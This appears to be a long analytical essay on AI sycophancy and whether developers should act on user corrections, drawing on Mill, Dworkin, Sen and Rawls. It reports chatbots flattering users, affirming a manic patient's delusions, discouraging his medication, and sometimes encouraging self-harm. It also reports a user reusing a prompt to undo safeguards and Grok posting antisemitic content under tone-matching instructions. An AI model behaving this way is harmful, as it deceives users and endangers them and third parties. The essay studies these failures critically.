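Users often like a model that agrees with them too readily, so they may not correct it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Talking to a sycophantic model made participants less inclined to act for the other person's benefit. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the answers that had impaired the raters' judgment.

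Ratings can also favour a model that misleads people about facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs.

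In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update exposed a very large number of people to this problem. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI blamed the combination and said the ratings had probably made the flattery worse. It didn't publish separate measurements for each change, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

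OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none of the tests a model had to pass measured sycophancy. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced an "overly supportive but disingenuous" model. It withdrew the update because its own monitoring and users' reactions over the first weekend showed that the model wasn't behaving as intended. In its fuller account, OpenAI also mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns. It has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

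Part of the remedy was more personalization, on the ground that one default can't suit everybody. This can help users who ask for blunt criticism, but the experiments with profiles suggest that it can also bring back flattery for individual users. OpenAI noted that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. The GPT-4o update failed in public, where users could compare answers and complain together. If a model flatters only the users whose profiles suggest they would like it, each of them may think that the model has got to know them well.

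### When a correction protects a delusion

Undue agreement is especially dangerous for someone losing touch with reality. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department about a week after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept around five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been perfected and should be studied. ChatGPT-4o had told him that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight and praised him for checking. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it.

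The chatbot also gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. The chatbot's advice against olanzapine was harmful whatever caused the psychosis. After several weeks of treatment under a care plan that barred him from using ChatGPT, he recognized that the conversations had amplified his ideas.

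Nothing in his transcript suggests that he had asked the chatbot to be so supportive, but other users have worked to keep that behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. One of these users asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into several later conversations, much like a saved instruction, to undo the developer's corrections. The user kept refining the message, and the chatbot claimed that it had produced a kind of consciousness.

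Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That figure includes messages that merely summarize what the user has said, which good listeners also do, so it overstates how often the chatbots agreed when they shouldn't have. The chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts are more alarming. Users expressed such thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of those cases. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

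These 19 people came forward because they had been harmed, so their conversations don't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbots caused it. Shah and Morrin cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, but many of them would presumably be ill without a chatbot. Research on causes has barely begun. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of them purely conceptual. In the seventh, which used simulated users, chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when users hinted at them than when users stated them openly. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, treat AI-induced psychosis as a working idea, not an established diagnosis. Moore and colleagues report that seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November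 2025 include allegations of addiction, delusions and suicide, but these allegations aren't evidence that ChatGPT caused the harm.

It also isn't clear that personalization is what draws people in. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. Some had a model that remembered their earlier conversations, some had one that knew their answers to a survey, and the rest had one without personal information. How close participants felt to the model, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. However, the researchers had instructed every version not to amplify emotions, after noticing this in a pilot. A model without that instruction might use what it remembers less cautiously. Five days is also short compared with the months that some of Moore's participants spent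 talking to chatbots.

### A preference to respect or a claim to challenge?

Users correct models for two reasons that call for different responses. Sometimes they want the model to respect a preference, for instance by writing less, starting with a favourite newspaper, or giving more weight to family duty. Other times they want it to accept a claim, such as that fraud decided an election or that a week without sleep is a sign of enlightenment. We can often tell which by asking whether the answer should change if somebody else asked the question. The model can give more weight to a career when it answers Nora than when it answers Martin. But if their fathers are in the same condition, it should give Nora and Martin the same estimate of the risk of another fall.

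A developer could therefore let memory change which considerations an answer discusses first, but not what it reports as true. A model can follow the preference in Hagar's publisher memory if the publisher's article is accurate. Distrust of the media is a reason to explain the evidence more carefully, but it doesn't make a conspiracy theory better supported. An explicit accuracy rule can help, since models became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when Costello and colleagues told them to provide only accurate information.

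Emphasis is harder to judge because it can mislead without any false statement. Suppose the model knows what Nora values and writes three paragraphs about what she would lose by giving up work, then half a sentence about her father's wish to stay at home. Everything in the answer may be true, and she could still understand her choice poorly. The developer could require the model to include any fact that might change her decision, whatever her profile, but somebody has to judge which facts those are, and Martin and Nora would choose different ones.

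Moral claims are also hard to classify. The Meta researchers have a label for claims based on values, which would cover Martin's view that children owe their parents care. Yet they also classify some moral and interpersonal claims as invalid, and they didn't assign the values label in advance to any of their 3,298 test messages. We therefore can't learn much from the 6.97-point increase about how a profile affects a model's agreement with a moral conviction like Martin's. A model could help Martin act on his conviction without telling him that every decent person shares it, which would be false. If he added that his sister had no right to refuse to help, the model would also have to consider her, even though she wasn't in the conversation.

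Religious experience and illness can also be hard to tell apart. Many people have what they regard as a spiritual awakening, and a model shouldn't treat every one of them as a patient. But the man in Shah and Morrin's report described his experience in the same words, and a rule that religious claims are never open to correction would have protected his delusion. The model didn't need to decide whether his awakening was real, because he had taken a large quantity of drugs and hardly slept for a week, and he needed medical help either way.

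The hardest corrections to handle look like preferences but affect whether the user will hear a warning. "Stop telling me to see a doctor" might come from a healthy person who is tired of standard disclaimers, or from someone in the early stages of mania. A model could follow that instruction when the user asks about a sore knee, and still suggest a doctor when she mentions that she hasn't slept for days. She may object that she has already told the model what she wants, which raises the question of when paternalism is justified.

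## When does one user's correction harm somebody else?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for her own good. Philosophers call this the harm principle. If it applied to chatbots, Nora could make the model stop suggesting a doctor even if that was unwise, but she couldn't make it help her hurt somebody else.

Mill didn't treat every loss as a harm in this sense. A candidate who fails an exam because a rival did better is worse off, but the rival hasn't wronged him. Mill also gave no weight to people's distaste for how others live. He thought a man's attachment to his own opinion outweighs a stranger's annoyance at it, just as an owner's wish to keep his purse outweighs a thief's wish to take it. Harm is, roughly, damage to interests that people have a right to keep safe. Circumstances matter too. Mill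 thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish a man who shouted it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

The harm principle limits coercion. A developer who ignores a correction doesn't coerce anyone, since Nora can take her question to another company's model, so the developer may have good reasons to refuse some corrections that harm nobody else. But if a correction does harm others, the developer can refuse it without deciding what is good for the user.

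### Preferences about other people

Mill's principle is about what people may do, but a developer who pools corrections also has to decide which preferences to count. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets or does oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get or do. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts those preferences, swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own, and theatregoers lose partly because their neighbours disapprove of them. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

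H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that the town counts the swimmer and the admirer only once each, and that leaving out the admirer would treat her as less than an equal. Hart seems right about the counting. But Dworkin also worried that how well a person does would depend on what strangers think of the way she lives. Nora has good reason to share this worry if the answers she gets depend on how many users disapprove of daughters who keep their jobs.

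The economist John Harsanyi, who defended utilitarianism, proposed a narrower exclusion. In a 1977 essay, he argued that a utilitarian should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but still count the same person's other preferences in full. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require us to help one person hurt another just because the first would enjoy it.

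The two rules disagree about preferences that are kind to others. In the earlier example of a chatbot that advises college applicants, suppose a well-off student complains that it never mentions Pell Grants, which she won't need. Her preference is external, so Dworkin's rule would discard it, whereas Harsanyi's would keep it. Harsanyi's result looks better here. But the student is also claiming that poorer applicants are missing money they could have had. Dworkin objected to adding up external preferences, not to considering arguments, so under his rule the developer can still check her claim and act on it without counting her preference.

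Either rule is hard to apply to a thumbs-down, which doesn't record a motive. Martin may mean that he wants to look after his own father, or that everybody should look after theirs. Dworkin accepted that people often can't separate the two kinds of preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists antisocial preferences among the known problems with training AI systems to satisfy what people want. It also points out that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. A reward model has no standard for this either, and will learn a spiteful preference as readily as a generous one if enough raters share it.

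Paid raters mostly judge answers to questions that somebody else asked, so strictly speaking, nearly all their ratings express external preferences. Asking them to imagine being the user, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF, should bring their ratings closer to personal preferences, but a rater who imagines being Nora may still imagine her with Martin's values.

### Whom a correction reaches

A developer can usually learn more about a correction's effects than about its motive. Some corrections affect only the user who makes them, as when Nora asks for shorter replies or more information about her pension.

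Other corrections change only the user's own answers but affect someone outside the conversation. Suppose Martin is planning who will look after his father, and tells the model to stop bringing up his sister's objections. His sister may end up doing half the work under a plan that ignored them.

Corrections can also change what the model tells other users, through training or new standing instructions. The same correction can have more than one of these effects. For example, if the developer uses Martin's instruction about his sister in training, it also affects what the model tells strangers.

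Hardly any choice affects only one person. If the model gives more weight to Nora's career, her father may spend his last years in a care home. Mill answered this objection by saying that conduct stops being a person's own business when it breaks a definite obligation to somebody else. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't help with Martin and Nora, because they disagree about what children owe their parents. Martin thinks Nora's choice wrongs her father, while Nora thinks it affects him without wronging him. A developer can't use the harm principle to stay out of that dispute, because the developer needs a view about obligations before deciding who has been harmed.

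### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

Even when everyone agrees about who should make which choices, letting people make them can conflict with giving them what they unanimously want. The economist Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the subject of a famous obscenity trial. Prude wants nobody to read the novel, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to see Prude forced to (Futility Closet, *The Liberal Paradox*, 2020).

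| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, because only his reading is at stake, and he prefers that nobody reads it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, and he prefers to read it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and Lewd reading it, both men prefer that Prude does.

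"Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it", "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it", so whichever outcome we choose, another one beats it.

Under the theorem, no rule for making collective choices can always find an unbeaten option if it accepts any set of rankings, prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options. "Paretian" refers to the second condition, which is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

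A developer has fewer ways around Sen's cycle than around Arrow's theorem, because the cycle prevents even the choice of a single best option, whereas Arrow required a complete collective ranking. Averaging scores from 0 to 100 doesn't help. Both men score "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", so the first always has the higher average and the second can never win. Either of the other two outcomes overrides one man's decision about his own reading.

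### The same cycle with two users

Imagine that an assistant can include or leave out the case for care homes when it answers Martin and Nora. Martin thinks the argument weakens people's sense of duty, so he wants neither of them to get it. If one of them has to get it, he would rather it were him, because he would resist it and Nora would act on it. Nora wants both of them to get it, and thinks Martin needs it more than she does. Unlike the single copy of the book, the argument can go to both of them, so there are four possible outcomes.

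| Who gets the case for care homes | Martin's ranking | Nora's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 |
| Martin only | 2 | 2 |
| Nora only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 1 |

If Martin and Nora each control a setting for their own answers, he turns the argument off and she turns it on, regardless of what the other does, so only Nora gets it. But both rank that outcome third and "Martin only" second. A developer who followed their unanimous preference would therefore switch both settings, giving Martin the argument he refused and taking it away from Nora, who asked for it.

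No sensible company would do this deliberately, but the example shows why a developer that lets users set their own answers can't also promise to do whatever all its users prefer. It can't make both promises because users also have preferences about each other's answers.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't belong in a collective ranking. People exercise their rights first, and a vote can then decide whatever remains open. Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd reads it, and nothing is left to vote on. For an assistant, this means that users' settings come first and pooled ratings decide only what users haven't set, such as the default. Nozick's reply is consistent with Sen's theorem because it gives up the rule that unanimous preferences always win, accepting an outcome that both people like less than another.

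The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people may waive a right when using it would backfire. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is Prude's worst outcome. So Prude waives his right and reads it himself, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it. Lewd has no reason to waive his own right.

Sen objected that somebody would have to enforce such a bargain. A promise about private reading is hard to check without intruding on people's lives, and once Prude had the book he would have every reason not to read it. The objection is stronger for chatbots. Martin might accept the case for care homes in return for Nora never seeing it, but they have never met, and she could get the argument from another model within a minute. Gibbard's solution might suit a couple who share an account, but it can't work for millions of strangers.

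Sen's own solution relies on people's attitudes to their preferences. Prude may dislike the idea of Lewd reading the book and still think that it's none of his business. If he doesn't want that preference counted, the two men's agreement no longer decides the outcome, and Lewd reads the book. Sen concluded in 1970 that individual liberty might depend less on finding the right voting rule than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices.

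A developer can build some of this into the feedback form by asking whether an answer was wrong for this user or would be wrong for anyone who asked. Martin could then say he doesn't want to see the case for care homes, without trying to keep it from Nora. If he says nobody should see it, the developer can ask why and consider his reasons, but needn't count his vote on what answers she gets.

Nozick's and Sen's replies lead to separate settings for Martin and Nora, which seems right for the two of them. But their fathers and Martin's sister have no settings, and neither does the other person in a quarrel.

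### Advice about a quarrel

In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues released *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which reported two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third and brought the total to 2,405 participants in the United States.

The researchers first tested how often models take the user's side when other people wouldn't. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but eleven models still sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Reddit's users have their own biases, but the researchers got similar results with judgments from paid workers instead.

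In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, each participant read one of four disputes adapted from such posts and imagined being the writer. They then read a reply that either approved of the writer's actions or agreed with Reddit users that they were wrong. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

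Participants rated how right they had been from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to improve the situation, or change their behaviour, and the researchers combined these ratings into one measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the differences between participants who got approval and those who got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
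|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants with an imagined conflict also wrote a message to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a critical reply and in 50% after an approving one. Neither tone nor the label affected these judgments, although people trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it.

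Yet participants rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the approving model again for a similar question. Many described it as fair or objective. In the experiment with labels, the adviser had more influence on people who saw it as more objective.

We can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference comes from approval, because Cheng and colleagues compared a model that approved with one that condemned. Perhaps the approving model left people's opinions unchanged and the critical one made them feel guilty. The researchers had no neutral comparison because, they explain, people often took a "neutral" reply as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and a person who had done nothing wrong would have been right not to apologize. The researchers also recorded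 what people said they should do, not whether they later called the friend they had quarrelled with.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does include a neutral model, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of its five studies also included a model that challenged the user. It found that a sycophantic model affects how people experience dealing with others, which makes it less likely that the harm comes only from unusually harsh criticism in the comparison group. But finding conversations with people tiring is different from refusing to apologize to them.

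*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an ordinary model made people's decisions less polarized on average, and more accurate where there was a correct answer, even though the model's writing was measurably sycophantic. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarization. So a somewhat agreeable adviser may still improve on a person's first thoughts, as long as it also supplies useful information. The study doesn't rule out harm in other settings, such as conflicts between groups, where its researchers say flattery might do more damage.

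Nobody in Cheng's experiments corrected the model, since the researchers had set its attitude in advance. But if a developer trained a model on these participants' ratings, some of the harm would fall on people such as a friend who never got an apology. She couldn't give the response a thumbs-down because she wouldn't know the conversation had taken place.

People may prefer agreement more strongly when the stakes are high. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake and by 16.3 when a lot was. Among Anthropic's paid raters, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points as the stakes rose. The groups might differ because Chatbot Arena voters had a personal stake in their questions, but they also saw different questions and answers.

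A separate setting for each user wouldn't protect the friend. If the user chooses a supportive adviser, the friend still gets no apology, even though the setting works as intended. A setting that makes the model challenge the user could help, but people who are sure they were right seem unlikely to choose it. Warnings don't help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels of increasing severity, up to one about the effects of sycophancy on relationships and well-being. None meaningfully increased people's willingness to repair a conflict or reduced their belief that they were right.

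Changing the default so that the model considers the absent person would probably be more effective. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain why these replies made people less willing to apologize. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method in which the model simulates the views of the people with a stake in the conflict. The paper warns that such a model may criticize users who did nothing wrong and may rely on stereotypes when simulating other people's views.

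Those risks are serious when a user describes a violent partner, because a model that described the partner's side too generously could push her towards a dangerous reconciliation. But a model can ask what happened, or mention how a friend might have felt, without deciding who was right. The user still decides what to do, and loses only the assurance that nobody could see the situation differently. If she tells the model to stop mentioning the friend, the developer has a reason to refuse that wouldn't apply to a request for shorter answers.

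### Grok and the complaints of political bias

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk, who also owns X. X users can tag Grok under a post to get a public reply, so a single correction can change what millions of people read. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's standing instructions and promised to publish them from then on, so outsiders could follow part of what happened next.

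In June, Grok told a user who had asked about political violence that more of it had come from the right than the left since 2016. *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot* (Gold) reports that the answer cited government and other sources. Musk called it a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a major update. He then asked users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths.

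On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jews. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok linked a woman in a screenshot to an X account that apparently wasn't hers, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and remarked on the account's Jewish surname. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. That day, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and stopped Grok's text replies. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

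xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July and gave a different explanation from the one most reporters had suggested. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts, the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions for 16 hours. It had tested the instructions and identified three as responsible. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another had it match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last had it reply like a human and keep things engaging. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces xAI's conclusion that these lines had made Grok reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

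Musk's complaints, the change to the published instructions and the posts are well documented, but the cause of the posts is not. xAI based its account on its own tests, which outsiders couldn't repeat. Gruber (2025) quotes Willison's observation that the line about offending people doesn't appear in xAI's published history of instructions. xAI said the line had come back through a separate piece of code, so its absence from that history doesn't make the explanation false, but it does mean the company hadn't published everything that shaped Grok's answers.

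Many news reports linked the posts to the line that xAI had added over the weekend. The timing supports this, and so does xAI's removal of the line on the day of the posts. But the worst posts didn't come until after the code update on Monday night. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* also reports that xAI brought the line back on 15 July, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought the line had caused the posts. xAI reversed both changes on the same day, so we can't separate their effects, and the two may have caused the posts together.

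We can also only infer that the complaints led to the new instructions, though the evidence for this inference is stronger. Musk had complained about Grok's reliance on the media and promised to fix it, and the new text was about media bias. The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* (2025) says that complaints from right-wing influencers about "woke" answers had prompted some of the changes to Grok. It also quotes a former employee who thought Musk was probably putting pressure on staff. But on the day of the posts, Fortune (2025) said it was still unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

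The political effect is easier to measure. The New York Times put 41 survey questions to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The instructions therefore seem to have caused the overall shift, but they controlled it imprecisely.

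Some of the complaints xAI acted on were also factually wrong. NPR notes that right-wing political violence had indeed been more frequent and deadly, but under the July instructions, Grok told the Times that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents. A complaint about emphasis might have been fair, but which side has been more violent is a question of fact.

The available evidence suggests that xAI heeded users who found Grok too left-wing, above all Musk, a user with the power to change the product. His opinions could influence Grok even without a new instruction. Willison quotes xAI's later admission that when people asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. On 8 July, the people goading Grok also got what they wanted. Jewish people suffered the most harm, but the owner of the wrongly tagged account was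 also harmed, as was everyone who asked a factual question and got a slanted answer. Users differ somewhat in what they call toxic, but a recommendation of mass murder isn't a borderline case.

Separate settings would have prevented part of this. If xAI had changed the political emphasis only for users who asked for it, the rest could have kept the earlier answers. Even then, it shouldn't have given anyone a false answer about political violence. Separate settings couldn't have contained the antisemitic posts, though, because a reply that one user requests on X is visible to everyone, including the people it attacks. Mill's distinction between a newspaper article and a speech to an angry crowd applies here because Grok was answering neo-Nazis in public while they urged it on. If xAI's explanation is correct, adapting to individual users made the posts worse, because one of the instructions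 xAI blamed was to match the tone of whoever was asking.

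## Should a model be neutral between its users' ideas of a good life?

Musk thought Grok sided with the left, and after xAI changed Grok's instructions, other users had reason to think it sided with him. Many people would prefer a model that takes neither side. Political philosophers have defended a similar ideal for governments, called neutrality, which holds that an institution should not favour one reasonable idea of a good life over another. The ideal was popular in the 1970s and 1980s and then lost many of its supporters. Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good*, which he called an autopsy of the ideal, explains that its supporters saw it as religious tolerance extended to every question about how to live.

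### Why a state might have to be neutral

People in free societies keep disagreeing about religion and morality. In *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher John Rawls (2005) attributes much of this disagreement to the "burdens of judgment", such as the difficulty of weighing different kinds of evidence and different values against each other. He thought people needn't be stupid or selfish to disagree. Martin and Nora could both think carefully about the same facts and still reach opposite conclusions about a care home.

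Rawls concluded that citizens should base their most important laws on reasons that people with other outlooks could also accept. Under his criterion of reciprocity, people who propose terms of cooperation must believe that others could reasonably agree to them as free equals, not because of weakness or manipulation. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) mentions Servetus, a theologian burned at the stake in Geneva in 1553. Servetus could understand why the reformer Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons.

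Ronald Dworkin, who wanted to leave external preferences out of collective decisions, defended neutrality as a form of equal respect. In January 1983 he argued in The New York Review of Books that a government fails to treat people as equals if it enforces a theory of how to live, even the best theory. He thought people should choose for themselves because the choice matters enormously, and he denied that neutrality depends on scepticism about values or on every life being equally good. So a neutral model wouldn't have to tell Martin that duty to parents is a matter of taste.

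Dworkin wanted governments to be neutral about what makes a life good but not about justice. His principle is awkward to apply to the care-home question, because Martin's view that children owe their parents care could be a claim about justice. Rawls's theory fits the case better because he separates fundamental political questions, such as who may vote, from people's wider moral outlooks, which would include most views about what a grown child owes a parent.

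In the interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Jonathan Quong, who defends a version of Rawls's theory, told Richard Marshall that liberal rights should provide a fair framework in which people with very different beliefs can pursue their own plans. If those rights existed to promote one ideal of life, such as personal autonomy, liberals would be using the state much like people who want it to promote Catholicism or Islam.

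Critics reply that people disagree about justice as much as they do about the good life, so it is arbitrary to keep only disputes about the good life out of politics. Quong answers that reasonable people who disagree about justice still share a standard for judging their dispute, since they all regard society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. An atheist and a devout Catholic who argue about sex before marriage may share no standard. Quong's answer is partly true by definition, because he counts people as reasonable only if they accept that ideal of society. But his distinction helps with Martin and Nora, who may share no standard for how much of her life a daughter owes her father. If they don't, a model that took one side couldn't give the other person a reason that he or she already accepts.

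In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten bases neutrality on fairness. He imagines a town that spends taxes on an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing for other pastimes. Anyone may take up lacrosse, but residents who don't care for it have paid for other people's enjoyment and have less money for their own. Patten thinks this denies them a fair opportunity for self-determination, by which he means pursuing their own idea of a good life. He thinks a government can override neutrality for a good enough reason, but needs a stronger reason when a policy touches on religion, family or culture. Patten thinks commitments like Martin's, which Martin couldn't abandon without feeling that he had betrayed his father, deserve the most protection.

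### What would count as neutral?

Patten distinguishes several meanings of neutrality, of which three matter most here.

| Kind of neutrality | An institution violates it when |
|---|---|
| Justification | its basic reason for a policy is that one way of life is better or worse than others |
| Effects | its policy makes some ways of life more successful than others, and it does nothing to offset this |
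| Treatment | its policies give some ways of life more help, or more hindrance, than others |

Neutrality of justification permits too much. A government could make one religion official to strengthen the state's authority, without judging the religion to be true. Similarly, a developer could train a model to side with Martin every time because his preferred answer wins the vote by 55 to 45. The developer wouldn't have judged either life to be better, but Nora wouldn't call the model neutral.

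Neutrality of effects is impossible. As Patten points out, even basic liberties make boring ways of life less popular, because people are free to abandon them. A model that provides accurate figures about falls also has unequal effects if the figures lead more families to choose care homes, but it would be absurd to withhold them for that reason.

Neutrality of treatment depends on what the institution provides, not on how things turn out. Patten gives the example of a town that lets any team sign up to use a field. The town treats softball and cricket alike, even though many residents want to play softball and so few want to play cricket that the cricketers may never get a game together.

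A model could come closest to this third kind. The developer can send it matched requests from users with different values, then compare how much information, practical help and criticism each user gets. Outsiders can run the same test, whereas they can only guess at the developer's reasons. But equal treatment is harder to measure in advice than in taxes, where rates can be compared directly. A model could give each side two paragraphs and still favor one by giving the other weaker arguments.

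According to Patten, a state can treat people neutrally in different ways. It can stay out of a matter, as when it separates church and state, or provide something almost everyone values, such as a fire service. It can also provide comparable things for different tastes, such as a skateboard park for some residents and squash courts for others. A model that refused to discuss care homes would be staying out of the matter, which doesn't help a user who must decide this month. A developer can do better with the other approaches.

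### Neutral answers to the care-home question

One design gives all users an answer they can all accept. For Martin and Nora, it would cover the risk of another fall, the costs, the help available at home and the need to ask their fathers what they want. Like the fire service, such an answer is useful to people with very different values. A developer could use Stray's rule of maximum equal approval to choose the wording, but the answer would share that rule's weakness when users want advice.

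In a second design, the model sets out the range of reasonable answers. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. The model would explain the case for looking after a father at home, for moving him to a care home and for hiring a live-in carer, and what somebody would have to value to choose each.

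The developer then has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include an answer if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it, though they allow further restrictions, such as for safety. Under Rawls's standard, popularity doesn't make a view reasonable. Suppose a fifth of users believe that daughters, but not sons, must give up work to look after their parents. A developer who counted opinions would include this view, but one who applied Rawls's criterion of reciprocity probably wouldn't present it as a reasonable rule for all women, since it gives them less claim than men to a life of their own.

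A third design gives each user a different answer. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully reflect a chosen value or perspective. Martin's answer would start with his duty to his father and explain how to arrange care at home, while Nora's would start with her work and explain how to choose a good care home.

Treatment is neutral only if everyone gets equally good help. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, steered answers matched users' values better when those users cared most about all people than when they cared most about achievement or dominance. Using the same method for everyone doesn't make the developer neutral in the way the town was when it opened its field to every sport. The town didn't cause the shortage of cricketers, but the developer trained the defaults that probably make some values harder to steer towards.

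Sorensen and colleagues also describe distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful to researchers who want to simulate a survey, but as a way of giving advice it amounts to a lottery. If users split 55 to 45 between Martin's view and Nora's, he has a 55% chance of getting the answer he wants and she has a 45% chance. The share of all users who get their preferred answer is

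$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$$

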